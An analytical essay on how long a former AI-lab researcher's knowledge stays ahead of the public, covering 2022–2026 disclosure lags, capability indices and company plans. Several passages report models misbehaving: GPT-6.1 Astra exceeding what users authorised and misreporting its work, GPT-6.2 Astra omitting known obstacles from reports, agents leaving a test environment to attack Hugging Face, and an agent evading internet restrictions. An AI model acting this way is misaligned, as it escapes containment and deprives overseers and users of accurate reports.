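The former researcher might still know things that the public doesn't. In this example, outsiders now need six months to learn what she saw on her last day, up from three. If the lab never releases the model, they may never learn that part of what she knows. Secrecy can therefore prolong her advantage over the public even as her knowledge becomes a worse guide to what the lab can do. For predicting AGI, knowing the lab's current position matters more than knowing more than the public. If progress is still accelerating, she is also likely to predict too late a date, because the lab was progressing more slowly when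 she left.

AI may not speed up research this much. Field and colleagues heard technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 of their interviews, and in 11 they heard that computing power could be a limit. If the doubters are right, companies will have less reason to withhold their models, and a former employee's knowledge will go out of date more slowly.

If the doubters are wrong, what she saw would still be useful as a minimum estimate of what her company can do. Suppose she can show that in March it had a model that could plan and run experiments without help. In September, outsiders can be fairly confident that the company can do at least that much, even if it has released nothing similar. But they shouldn't assume that her account describes its latest model.

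## How far unreleased models have run ahead of public ones

When a researcher leaves a frontier AI company, the strongest model she has used is often one the public hasn't seen. How long that keeps her ahead depends on how soon the company announces the model and how soon it lets outsiders use it. Since 2025, companies have several times announced a model well before releasing it, or without releasing it at all.

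The table below gives dates for nine models. A model counts as disclosed once the company has said publicly what it can do, regardless of earlier press rumours, and as public once ordinary customers can use it. If the date staff first had a model is unpublished, the table gives a date by which they must have had it, so the interval is a minimum.

| Model | Inside the company | Outsiders told | Public able to use it | Disclosure lag | Internal lead |
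|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of pretraining) | March 2023 | March 2023 | About 7 months | About 7 months |
| o1 | November 2023 or earlier (technique only) | September 2024 | September 2024 | About 10 months, for the technique | About 10 months, for the technique |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | By July 2025 | July 2025 | Not at the time | Unknown | Several months planned |
| GPT-5 | At least four weeks before release | August 2025 | August 2025 | At least 4 weeks | At least 4 weeks |
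| Claude Mythos Preview | At least six weeks before announcement | April 2026 | No general release | At least 6 weeks | No clear end |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before 7 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | From 4 September 2026 | Unknown | At least 4 weeks |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 28 August 2026 (training began) | 8 September 2026 | Apparently not by 1 December 2026 | 11 days | Over 13 weeks so far |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Before late September 2026 | Late September 2026 | Never | Unknown | Ended in effect by GPT-6.2 |
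| GPT-6.2 Astra | Before 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

### The age of a model and the age of an idea

GPT-4 is the simplest case. OpenAI finished pretraining it in August 2022, then released it and gave the first official account of its abilities about seven months later, in March 2023. Staff had only an unpolished model in the autumn of 2022, but they could already see that a much stronger one was possible, which is what a forecaster would most have wanted to know.

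The ten-month figure for o1 measures the age of the technique at release, rather than the age of the finished model. It starts in November 2023, when the press reported on Q*, OpenAI's early reasoning work. At that point OpenAI had a promising way of training models to reason, but it still had to test the method, apply it in a large training run, and turn the result into a product. The finished model was therefore less than ten months old when o1 came out, but OpenAI hasn't said how old it was.

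It therefore doesn't follow that OpenAI staff were using a model as good as o1 in 2023, or that the company must now have something ten months ahead of its public models.

Knowing about the technique early was still useful, but an employee had to judge whether the first results would keep improving with more training, whereas an employee with access to GPT-4 only had to try it.

### "Not that far ahead"

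Willison quotes Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as saying publicly in mid-2024 that the labs had capable models, "and they're not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. She called this a completely different path from that of earlier technologies and said it gave people time to get a feel for AI's abilities and risks.

Many people took this as a forecast. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* inferred that a significant improvement was unlikely soon, and added that language models had made no significant progress in logic since GPT-4. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, took her remark as confirmation that progress from building larger models had plateaued, and accused OpenAI of bluffing.

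About three months later OpenAI released o1, whose main improvement was in reasoning. The forecast people drew from Murati's remark was wrong, though the remark itself may have been true. If she meant that the public would soon catch up with the labs, a wait of three months fits what she said. If she meant that the internal models were only slightly more capable, whether she was right depends on how good OpenAI's reasoning models were on the day she spoke, which outsiders still don't know. The reasoning technique was at least seven months old by then, and as chief technology officer she presumably knew about it.

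She also had a reason to describe the gap as small, since a large hidden lead would have weakened her defense of OpenAI's strategy of releasing AI gradually so that the public could prepare. The Decoder also reported that Kevin Scott, chief technology officer of OpenAI's partner Microsoft, was meanwhile promising major advances before the end of the year. Both executives were well placed to know what was coming, but their statements would have given an outsider opposite expectations.

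A former insider can mislead people in the same way without meaning to. Suppose she says that when she left, her lab had nothing dramatically better than its public models. Even if she was right, a model in training or a method that has only worked on a small scale can improve a great deal in three months, so outsiders can infer very little from her statement about what the lab has by then.

### Models that companies announced and kept back

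OpenAI disclosed GPT-4 and o1 by releasing them. In July 2025, however, it announced that an unreleased experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. It said it didn't plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

An employee who resigned that August could have told you more about the model, such as what it was like to use and where it failed. But it was already public that a language model could now solve problems of that difficulty, which was the fact most relevant to a forecast.

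GPT-5 followed the older pattern a month later. Outside testers had access to it for four weeks before its release. OpenAI's internal lead was at least that long, because the company must have had a nearly finished model before giving it to testers.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, the model with the large jump in cyber capabilities, from general release. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, staff had it for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it; Buck's figure is about a month. By either figure, the delay before announcement was much shorter than GPT-4's.

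It's harder to say when the internal lead ended. Anthropic released a later model, Fable 5, in June 2026, about two months after the announcement. If Fable 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview, the public waited about three and a half months for a model that capable, counting the six weeks before the announcement. If Fable 5 was weaker at some tasks, or refused to do them, the lead on those tasks lasted longer.

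### GPT-6 Astra and the mathematics model

On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its unreleased model had reached "critical", the most serious level in its safety framework. On 3 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that a limited set of organisations could use the model that day and that paying customers could use it over the following days. Customers on the Business and Pro plans began to get it first, on 4 September, according to Hall (2026) in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. The public therefore waited at least four weeks after OpenAI first described Astra's possible dangers.

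Even after its release, the public version of Astra refused advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing a working attack on a software flaw, according to the Bulgarian news report *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* in Стандарт. OpenAI planned to gradually give vetted security specialists a less restricted version. The internal lead on those tasks therefore continued after the release, although outsiders had known for weeks that Astra might be very good at them.

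While OpenAI was releasing GPT‑6 Astra, it already had an internal model that it considered "significantly more capable", according to its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). OpenAI had been training this model since 28 August. The model produced a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a smoothly moving fluid could reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether this was possible.

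The dates are unusually precise:

- On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents powered by the model to work on the problem.
- On 5 September, about 88 hours later, they reached the result.
- Over the next 17 hours, GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs.
- On 8 September, OpenAI published the proof and told the public about the model.

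An OpenAI researcher who resigned on 4 September, while customers were first seeing Astra, would have known that it was no longer the company's best model. The public learned this four days later. She might not have seen the best version of the internal model, because OpenAI moved the agents to a further-trained version during the effort.

The disclosure lag was probably longer than eleven days, however. OpenAI staff had noticed what OpenAI calls a "step change in performance" by 1 September, four days after training began. That is very little time to pretrain a frontier model from scratch, so the company was more likely training an existing base model further, and some staff would have known about that base model earlier.

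The public still had to wait for the model itself. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On 6 October the company published a much larger collection, in which Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* counts 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gave no release date for the model and said only that the company was working to release it responsibly.

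In early November, Sam Altman told an audience in Abu Dhabi that the model was the next GPT and would be out soon, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：攻下千禧难题的GPT，即将上线* (2026). The report needs some caution because it also has him saying that the agents chose their own directions without human guidance, whereas OpenAI describes staff moving agents onto Navier–Stokes and passing useful ideas from one group to another.

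Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, but this was probably a different model from the mathematics model. The company presented it as a better and cheaper Astra for professional work. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), it scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step office tasks, at less than a third of the cost. On 1 December, Altman was still describing OpenAI's "next class of models" as something to come, according to PTI's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). He didn't mention the mathematics model by name. If that model was still unreleased that day, OpenAI's staff had been ahead of the public for more than 13 weeks, counting from the start of its training. The public had known about the model for 12 of those weeks.

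### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It dropped the planned release in late September 2026 after internal tests raised safety and alignment concerns (Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised, or at telling them what work it had done.

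About seven weeks later, OpenAI announced a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, and released it to paying users and developers the same day. It is presumably at least as capable as the model OpenAI had shelved. By 17 November, an employee who had used GPT-6.1 Astra every day and left in late September would have lost most of her advantage in knowing what it could do.

Her knowledge of its behaviour may have stayed ahead of public knowledge for longer. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found the new models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. Someone who had watched the company try to fix that fault could tell outsiders how hard it was, which they couldn't learn from using GPT-6.2. This would be more useful to a regulator than to someone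 trying to predict the date of AGI.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also shows why a table of release dates can mislead. People outside OpenAI needed only an equally good model to catch up with what Astra could do, but because Astra has no release date, the table could make its internal lead look endless.

### What outsiders learn from an announcement

OpenAI's employees lost much of their forecasting advantage on the day the company published the Navier–Stokes proof. Outside forecasters could revise their predictions as soon as they read that a model had solved a famous open problem, even if they couldn't use the model themselves. The employees kept their full advantage in access to the model.

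How much they lose depends on what the company publishes. The Navier–Stokes announcement was fairly detailed. A group of about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof, writing about 130 billion output tokens (the small pieces of text that models produce) in the process. At Rojas's price of $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, that much output from a public model would cost about $5.2 million, excluding charges for input text.

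A company's staff can see impressive results early partly because the company spends more on a problem than a customer would, so such results don't by themselves show that its internal model is far ahead. But for the October collection, OpenAI put the average result at the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which many customers could afford. That makes it more likely that the model really was better. OpenAI also published statistics on how many problems it had attempted, so readers can check whether it had picked a few successes from a great many failures.

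A lab can also announce a result without releasing the evidence. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced three more results. It released the model's work on two of them but withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a committee of five physicists wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Until then, outsiders know what OpenAI claims but can't check it.

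OpenAI produced its Yang–Mills proof on 9 September and the Lean version on 16 October, according to a company statement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog. OpenAI said it had waited for the Lean version because the work was so long and complex. It disclosed the result 47 days after producing the proof, compared with three days for Navier–Stokes, although it produced both proofs within a week. An employee who left in mid-September could have known about Yang–Mills for more than a month before the public did.

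That advantage probably helped forecasters little. By mid-September the public already knew that OpenAI had a model that could solve a problem of this kind, so a second example would have changed most forecasts much less than the first. Outsiders can have a fairly current idea of how capable AI is in general even when individual results stay undisclosed for a long time.

Even published results can take outsiders a while to interpret. It took outsiders four weeks to discover that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof didn't match the written one. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed this on 6 October. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. The main conclusion seems to have survived.

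The announcements also concentrate on mathematics. They reveal little about how well the model designs experiments, writes software or works unsupervised on a long project, all of which matter more for AGI as OpenAI defines it. Staff who used the model for their own work could compare it with Astra on such tasks. A former insider who had done this would still know something important that the public didn't after 8 September, and would probably keep that advantage until customers could try the model.

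### Whether the gap widened in 2026

There is a good case that the gap between unreleased and public models widened in 2026. The clearest measurement for 2025 is the four weeks that testers had GPT-5 before its release. In 2026, the public waited about three and a half months for a model that may have matched Mythos Preview, and still did not have OpenAI's mathematics model after more than 13 weeks. Companies also restricted the most dangerous abilities of the models they released. These delays and restrictions fit the predictions of growing secrecy, although OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly given safety rather than competition as their reason.

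Safety problems also slowed OpenAI's work. Bloomberg reports that the company paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. The pause may have delayed the mathematics model's release, though OpenAI hasn't said so. A delay like this keeps a model from the public for longer, but staff also see less new progress in the meantime.

The lead of unreleased models over public ones may not be widening. OpenAI kept GPT-4 unreleased for seven months in 2022 and 2023, and none of the 2026 leads has clearly passed that. GPT-5's four-week lead is only a minimum, and if staff had used the model for three months before release, much of the apparent change since 2025 would disappear. The leads are also measured from different points, GPT-4's from the end of pretraining and the mathematics model's from the start of a training run, and changing the starting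 points could produce almost any trend.

OpenAI has also released most of its flagship models for ordinary customers soon after the previous one. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, even though OpenAI had abandoned a model in between. An employee who knows only about the next ordinary version is unlikely to be more than a few months ahead of the public.

The wait to use the very best models has probably grown since 2025, from something like weeks to several months, but the wait to hear about them hasn't clearly grown. Among the 2026 models with a measurable disclosure lag, outsiders heard about the mathematics model within 11 days of the start of training, and about Mythos Preview after six weeks or a little more. Both lags are much shorter than the seven months for GPT-4, and shorter than the 2.5 months of foresight that Buck estimates an employee's information is worth. These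 are only two cases, but both models mattered a great deal.

Unreleased models may be further ahead of public ones in ability than they used to be, even if the time gap hasn't grown. In 2024, OpenAI's chief technology officer said the lab's models weren't far ahead of the free ones. In September 2026, the company described its internal model as significantly more capable than a flagship it had released five days earlier. OpenAI had an interest in how people saw its progress, but the second statement came with a proof that others could examine. If models now improve this much in a few weeks, the public can be far behind even when the disclosure lag is short.

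### Models that never appear in the table

All these figures leave out models that no outsider has heard of. A model can enter the table only if its developer announces it, somebody leaks it, or an incident exposes it. If a company had kept a powerful model secret since 2024, the measured disclosure lags would be the same.

The public learned of at least one internal model by accident. According to Стандарт, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release played the main part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. If its agents had stayed inside their test environment, the public might never have known it existed. Companies train many research models to test ideas, and most are probably less capable than the next product, but outsiders can't check this because they have no list of the models.

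The OpenAI safety report quoted by thezvi calls GPT-6.2 Astra the company's "first externally released model" to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, a level in OpenAI's safety framework that concerns a model's ability to help develop AI. This wording also leaves open the possibility that an unreleased model may have reached the threshold earlier. The mathematics model would be an obvious candidate, though the wording doesn't imply that any such model exists.

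Recent cases make disclosure lags look shorter than they are. Suppose a company finishes four models in September, announces two after one month, and announces the other two after a year. A count in December would include only the first two, each with a lag of one month. The true average is six and a half months, but nobody can calculate it until the following September. This could partly explain the short lags measured for 2026, and a count made in 2028 may include 2026 models that outsiders don't know about today.

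There is a smaller bias in the other direction for internal leads. Models that companies announce and then withhold get more attention than models released on the day they are announced. The table includes most of the famous withheld models of 2025 and 2026 but leaves out dozens of ordinary releases, so it probably overstates how long the public usually waits. Undisclosed models could still be much further ahead than any in the table.

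A former insider is one of the few people who can tell outsiders about an unreleased model. If she left three months ago and describes a model her company has never mentioned, the dates in the table give no strong reason to doubt her, because GPT-4 and the work behind o1 stayed undisclosed for longer than that. If she left two years ago and her company still hasn't revealed a comparable model, it would have had to hide the model for more than twice as long as any case in the table. By then it is more likely that the model was less impressive than she thought, or that others have already released something as good.

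## How new models and changed plans overtake what a leaver knew

Outsiders catch up with what a former employee knew about capabilities once any company releases a model as good as the best one she saw. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, is the most convenient scale for dating that moment. It combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score per model. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI says a gap of 8 points is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

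### A new leader every seven weeks

GPT-4 had the highest score of any public model for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Someone who left OpenAI on the day GPT-4 came out could have kept describing the best public model correctly for almost a year. From February 2024 to June 2026, Epoch AI counts 17 leading models. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead, o1's, lasted 98 days.

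The steps between leading models have become smaller as well as more frequent, as *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (The Decoder) points out. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, the average step was a little over 2 points. GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5 by only 0.3, well within the margin of error. Epoch counts any increase as a new lead and says several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

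It also recalculates old scores as new results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro is narrowly ahead of Claude Fable 5 in one edition and narrowly behind it in a later one. The number of leaders is therefore a bit arbitrary, but the total rise of 36 points in just over two years is far too large to be explained by how the scores are calculated.

OpenAI built ten of the 13 models that took the lead between September 2024 and June 2026. A researcher who left OpenAI in that period may well have used the next leading model before the public did, but a rival's staff had no such warning. For example, someone who left Google on 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro took the lead, and had seen no better model would have been behind the public 23 days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro.

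The top-ranked model has kept changing since June. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 later passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at its most expensive setting, and that the top models are tied one setting lower.

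### From points to months

The best public score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI compares this with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the data at April 2024 and found a rise of about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. Both analyses show that progress roughly doubled in speed during 2024. Extending a straight line through the later scores gives 165 for early September 2026, very close to Astra's score.

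This gives a rough way of converting an insider's lead into time. If the best model she saw is g points above the best public one, and the public frontier rises by r points a year, outsiders catch up after about

T = 12g / r

months. At 14 points a year, a lead of 3 points lasts about two and a half months and a lead of 14 points lasts a year. If r doubles, the lead lasts half as long. That could matter soon, because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has suggested in a heavily redacted study that AI may be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. That claim comes by way of Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the public scores don't yet show such a jump.

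The formula assumes smooth progress, but the frontier moves only when a company releases something, so a lead can end much earlier or somewhat later than T.

### A researcher who left in April 2024

Suppose a researcher left OpenAI on 1 April 2024 after using an internal model as good as o1-preview, the first public version of o1. (Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI had one that good by then.) In Epoch's September 2026 edition, o1-preview scores 135.8. Claude 3 Opus, the best public model on the day she left, scores 126.5, so the internal model was 9.3 points ahead.

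| Date | Best public model | ECI | Compared with the best model she saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 9.3 points worse |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 5.8 points worse |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 0.9 points better |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.9 points better |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 14.2 points better |
| Early September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | About 30 points better |

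Her lead lasted about five and a half months, not the year and a half it would have lasted at 6 points a year. It ended on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview itself, together with the slightly higher-scoring o1-mini. Errors in the index scores could only mean that the public caught up sooner, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model before September, falls below the whole range that Epoch considers plausible for o1-preview.

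Even if OpenAI had kept the model secret, her lead would probably have lasted less than a year. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that scores 139.7, on 20 January 2025, less than ten months after she left. DeepSeek might have needed longer without o1 as an example. But on 5 February Google released a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that matched o1-preview's score, and Epoch classes it as a non-reasoning model.

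After 12 September 2024, anyone who had tried the new models knew at least as much as she did about what AI could do, though she might still have known things they didn't about how OpenAI trained those models. Two years later, the best public model was about 30 points ahead of anything she had seen, more than three times the lead she had when she left.

Suppose a colleague left on 7 August 2025, the day GPT-5 came out, and he too had seen a model 9.3 points better than the best public model. His model would then score 159.3. GPT-5.4 Pro fell just short of this in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 Pro passed it on 23 April, eight and a half months after he left, compared with the eight months the formula predicts. If his model had been only 5 points ahead, GPT-5.2 Pro would have caught up with it in December 2025, after four months.

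A 9.3-point lead is probably a high estimate for August 2025. OpenAI's unreleased Olympiad model may have been that far ahead in mathematics, but it has no ECI score. Epoch AI needs at least four benchmark results to rate a model, and companies rarely publish that many for an unreleased one, so any score a former researcher gives such a model from memory is a guess.

A single score also leaves out differences between subjects. Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. Outsiders could catch up with a former employee in mathematics months before they did in programming.

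### Remembering the pace

A former researcher may accept that her knowledge of models is out of date and still trust her sense of how fast they improve. That sense can mislead her more than her outdated knowledge, because she has less reason to check it.

If the researcher who left in April 2024 had assumed that models would improve from the one she had seen at the old rate of 6 points a year, she would have expected a score of about 150 by September 2026. GPT-5 reached that score in August 2025, 13 months earlier. She might have made a better forecast, since she had seen reasoning models and could have guessed that they would speed up progress, but nothing that had happened by the day she left could have told her by how much.

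Someone who left at the end of 2024 could have made the opposite mistake. In the previous six months the best public score had risen from 130 to almost 143, a rate of about 25 points a year. At that pace it would have passed 185 by September 2026, about 20 points above Astra's score. Both researchers would have remembered the pace correctly, but an outsider who looked at Epoch's chart in 2026 would have avoided both errors.

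### Progress measured in hours

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a human expert would need. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%.

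The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the length of task a model can handle at about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can handle tasks of about a working week. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is 60 times as long as o1's limit.

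Estimates of the doubling time vary with the period they cover. In January 2026, METR (2026) put it at about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR corrected a mistake in its measurements that March, so the shortest figure may be somewhat off. Faisal gives about 110 days (3.6 months) for METR's update of November 2026. Horizons grow less than fourfold in a year if they double every 196 days, but tenfold if they double every 110. At the faster rate, a former employee who last saw a model with a two-hour horizon would find the public using one with a 20-hour horizon a year later.

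These figures are much less certain than they look. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, and a METR staff member called the measurement "extremely noisy". By May 2026 METR had warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable because its tests had too few tasks that long. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer tasks, but the rest of its title says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

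A bigger problem is that most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that real work is messier. He says the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could reliably do grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. Four months of data from one company can't settle this, since staff may hand over harder jobs as the models get better.

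If Naam is right, some of what a former researcher saw goes out of date faster than the rest. Her memory of how well models wrote code in 2025 would be nearly useless by now. But if she had watched them choose poor research directions, that might still be roughly true, and it bears more directly on when AI could replace researchers. She wouldn't necessarily know more than the public, though, because people can see the same weakness in the models they use.

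### Plans that changed

OpenAI changed its plans for o3, the successor to o1, twice in under four months. It announced the model on 20 December 2024 and said it would come out shortly after a smaller version, o3-mini, which was released on 31 January 2025. It then said it would never release o3 separately. In early April, according to Signal to Noise's *o3 in 2 weeks and Former OpenAI Researcher Predicts 2027 ASI*, Sam Altman said o3 was coming in about two weeks after all, and that GPT-5 would take a few months longer. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April and GPT-5 on 7 August.

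A researcher who resigned from OpenAI in March 2025 would have known a plan that was out of date within weeks. She would also have known an earlier version of the model, which Altman said OpenAI had since "really improved". The plan changed even though Altman had said around the start of the year that the roadmap would be much clearer from then on. Signal to Noise suggested that OpenAI might have been reacting to Google's Gemini 2.5, which had just taken the lead, or might have been short of chips. If Gemini was the reason, nobody at OpenAI could have predicted the change from the company's own roadmap.

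Google shelved its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026, according to United Daily News, but kept updating the smaller Flash model, with version 3.5 in May, 3.6 in July and 3.7 in August. Its next large models belonged to the Gemini 4 series. OpenAI likewise replaced GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6.2.

Safety incidents changed plans even faster. On 18 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused most work on its most capable models after an agent in a training run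 got around its internet restrictions.

A researcher who left OpenAI on 20 August would have known that its biggest training run was on hold. The hold ended eight days later, and that same day OpenAI began training the mathematics model that soon produced the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI hasn't said whether this was the run it had held back. If the researcher had told an interviewer in mid-September that progress at OpenAI had stalled, she would have been less up to date than anyone who had read the news.

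### When a roadmap is worse than nothing

Knowing a lab's plan hurts a person's forecasts only if they trust the plan for too long. Suppose a former employee knows that her old lab intends to release a model by the end of June, and she puts the chance of a release by then at 95%. An outsider who knows nothing about the plan says 50%. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

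The outsider scores 0.25 whatever happens. The former employee scores almost 0 if the lab keeps to its plan and about 0.90 if it doesn't. On average, she beats him only if there is a more than 72.5% chance that the lab will keep to its plan.

If a lab has a 10% chance each month of dropping or delaying a plan, the plan has a 73% chance (0.9^3) of surviving three months and a 66% chance of surviving four. On these invented numbers, from about the fourth month, a former employee who remains 95% sure of the plan does worse than an outsider who gives it a 50% chance. If she lowers her estimate to 66%, she does slightly better than the outsider again. Having watched many plans change, she may also be good at judging how quickly to lower it.

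Changes like these matter much more for predicting product launches than for predicting AGI. At 14 ECI points a year, a two-week halt in progress would reduce the year's gain by about half a point, which could hardly change a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030. A former insider's old roadmap should affect her AGI forecast only if it contained something larger, such as a decision to abandon a whole line of research or to build far more computing power.

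### Why computing plans last longer

A lab's data centre plans are harder to change quickly than its training plans. It can stop a training run in an afternoon, but it has to find a site, secure electricity, order chips and pay for construction long before it can use a new data centre. Once it has signed the contracts, withdrawing is expensive, and it can't speed up construction just because a rival has released a new model. Someone who left in 2026 knowing how much computing power her company had ordered for 2028 could still have a useful estimate in 2028, even if every model she had used was obsolete by then.

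This knowledge is also more relevant to AGI than a release date. Computing power limits how large a model a company can train, how many experiments it can run and how many AI agents it can set to work. Training stopped during the pauses of August and September 2026, but the machines stayed in place for when it resumed.

Construction can run late, and a company can sell or rent out capacity it no longer wants. It can also shift computing power between customers and research within days. Someone who knows the total planned for 2028 therefore can't tell how much will go into building better models.

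Most of what a leaver knows about data centre plans isn't private. A large data centre involves landowners, power companies, lenders and chip suppliers, and outsiders can watch it being built. Unlike outsiders, a former employee may know whether the contracts let her company back out and how much of the new capacity it meant to keep for its own research.

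## How quickly company secrets reach outsiders

The best-known estimate of how long manufacturers' technical secrets last comes from a survey that the American economist Edwin Mansfield published in 1985. It covered a random sample of 100 US firms with large research and development (R&D) programmes in 13 manufacturing industries. According to Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021), in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, rivals learned of a firm's major R&D decisions within 18 months in more than half of cases. They learned how a new product worked within about a year of its development.

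### A year or so, in most industries

Mansfield's figure for decisions is measured from when the firm makes the decision, while the figure for technical detail is measured from when the firm has a finished product. If a drug company spends two years developing a product, its rivals will probably hear about the project well before the product exists and work out the details about a year after it is finished.

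AI companies often finish a product before their plans for it would leak at this speed. In November 2024, OpenAI set a goal of building a coding agent, and it launched Codex in May 2025, so the public learned of the plan from the launch. Mansfield's figure for how quickly technical details leak is more useful here, because a company can release a model without disclosing its training methods.

In 2014, Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen asked small and medium-sized firms in Flanders similar questions. Of the 423 firms in their main sample, 65% said that important R&D decisions had leaked to competitors at some point. Among the 82 firms that could say how long this took, the average was 14.9 months. About 40% of them said less than a year, and 30% said 18 months or more. These figures show no sign that leaks have sped up since the 1980s, despite the internet.

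The average is rough because the firms found it hard even to estimate the timing. A firm may also notice a leak only when a rival's product appears, which would make the reported delay too long. But the average leaves out every secret that hasn't leaked yet, which makes it too short. It isn't clear which error is larger.

Both surveys also measure leaks to competitors, who have better ways of finding things out than the public does. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) explains that engineers who need specialised know-how usually can't find it in print, and the people most likely to have it work for firms making similar products, so engineers ask each other. This is much like the gossip between labs that Buck describes. A secret can therefore be well known in the industry but unknown to a senator or a journalist. A researcher who has left may gradually drop out of these conversations,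 since she has less and less to offer in return.

### How Chinchilla got out

The Chinchilla scaling laws are a good test of how long an AI secret lasts, because people at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly knew them before DeepMind published them in March 2022. The computing power needed to train a language model, C, is roughly

C = 6ND

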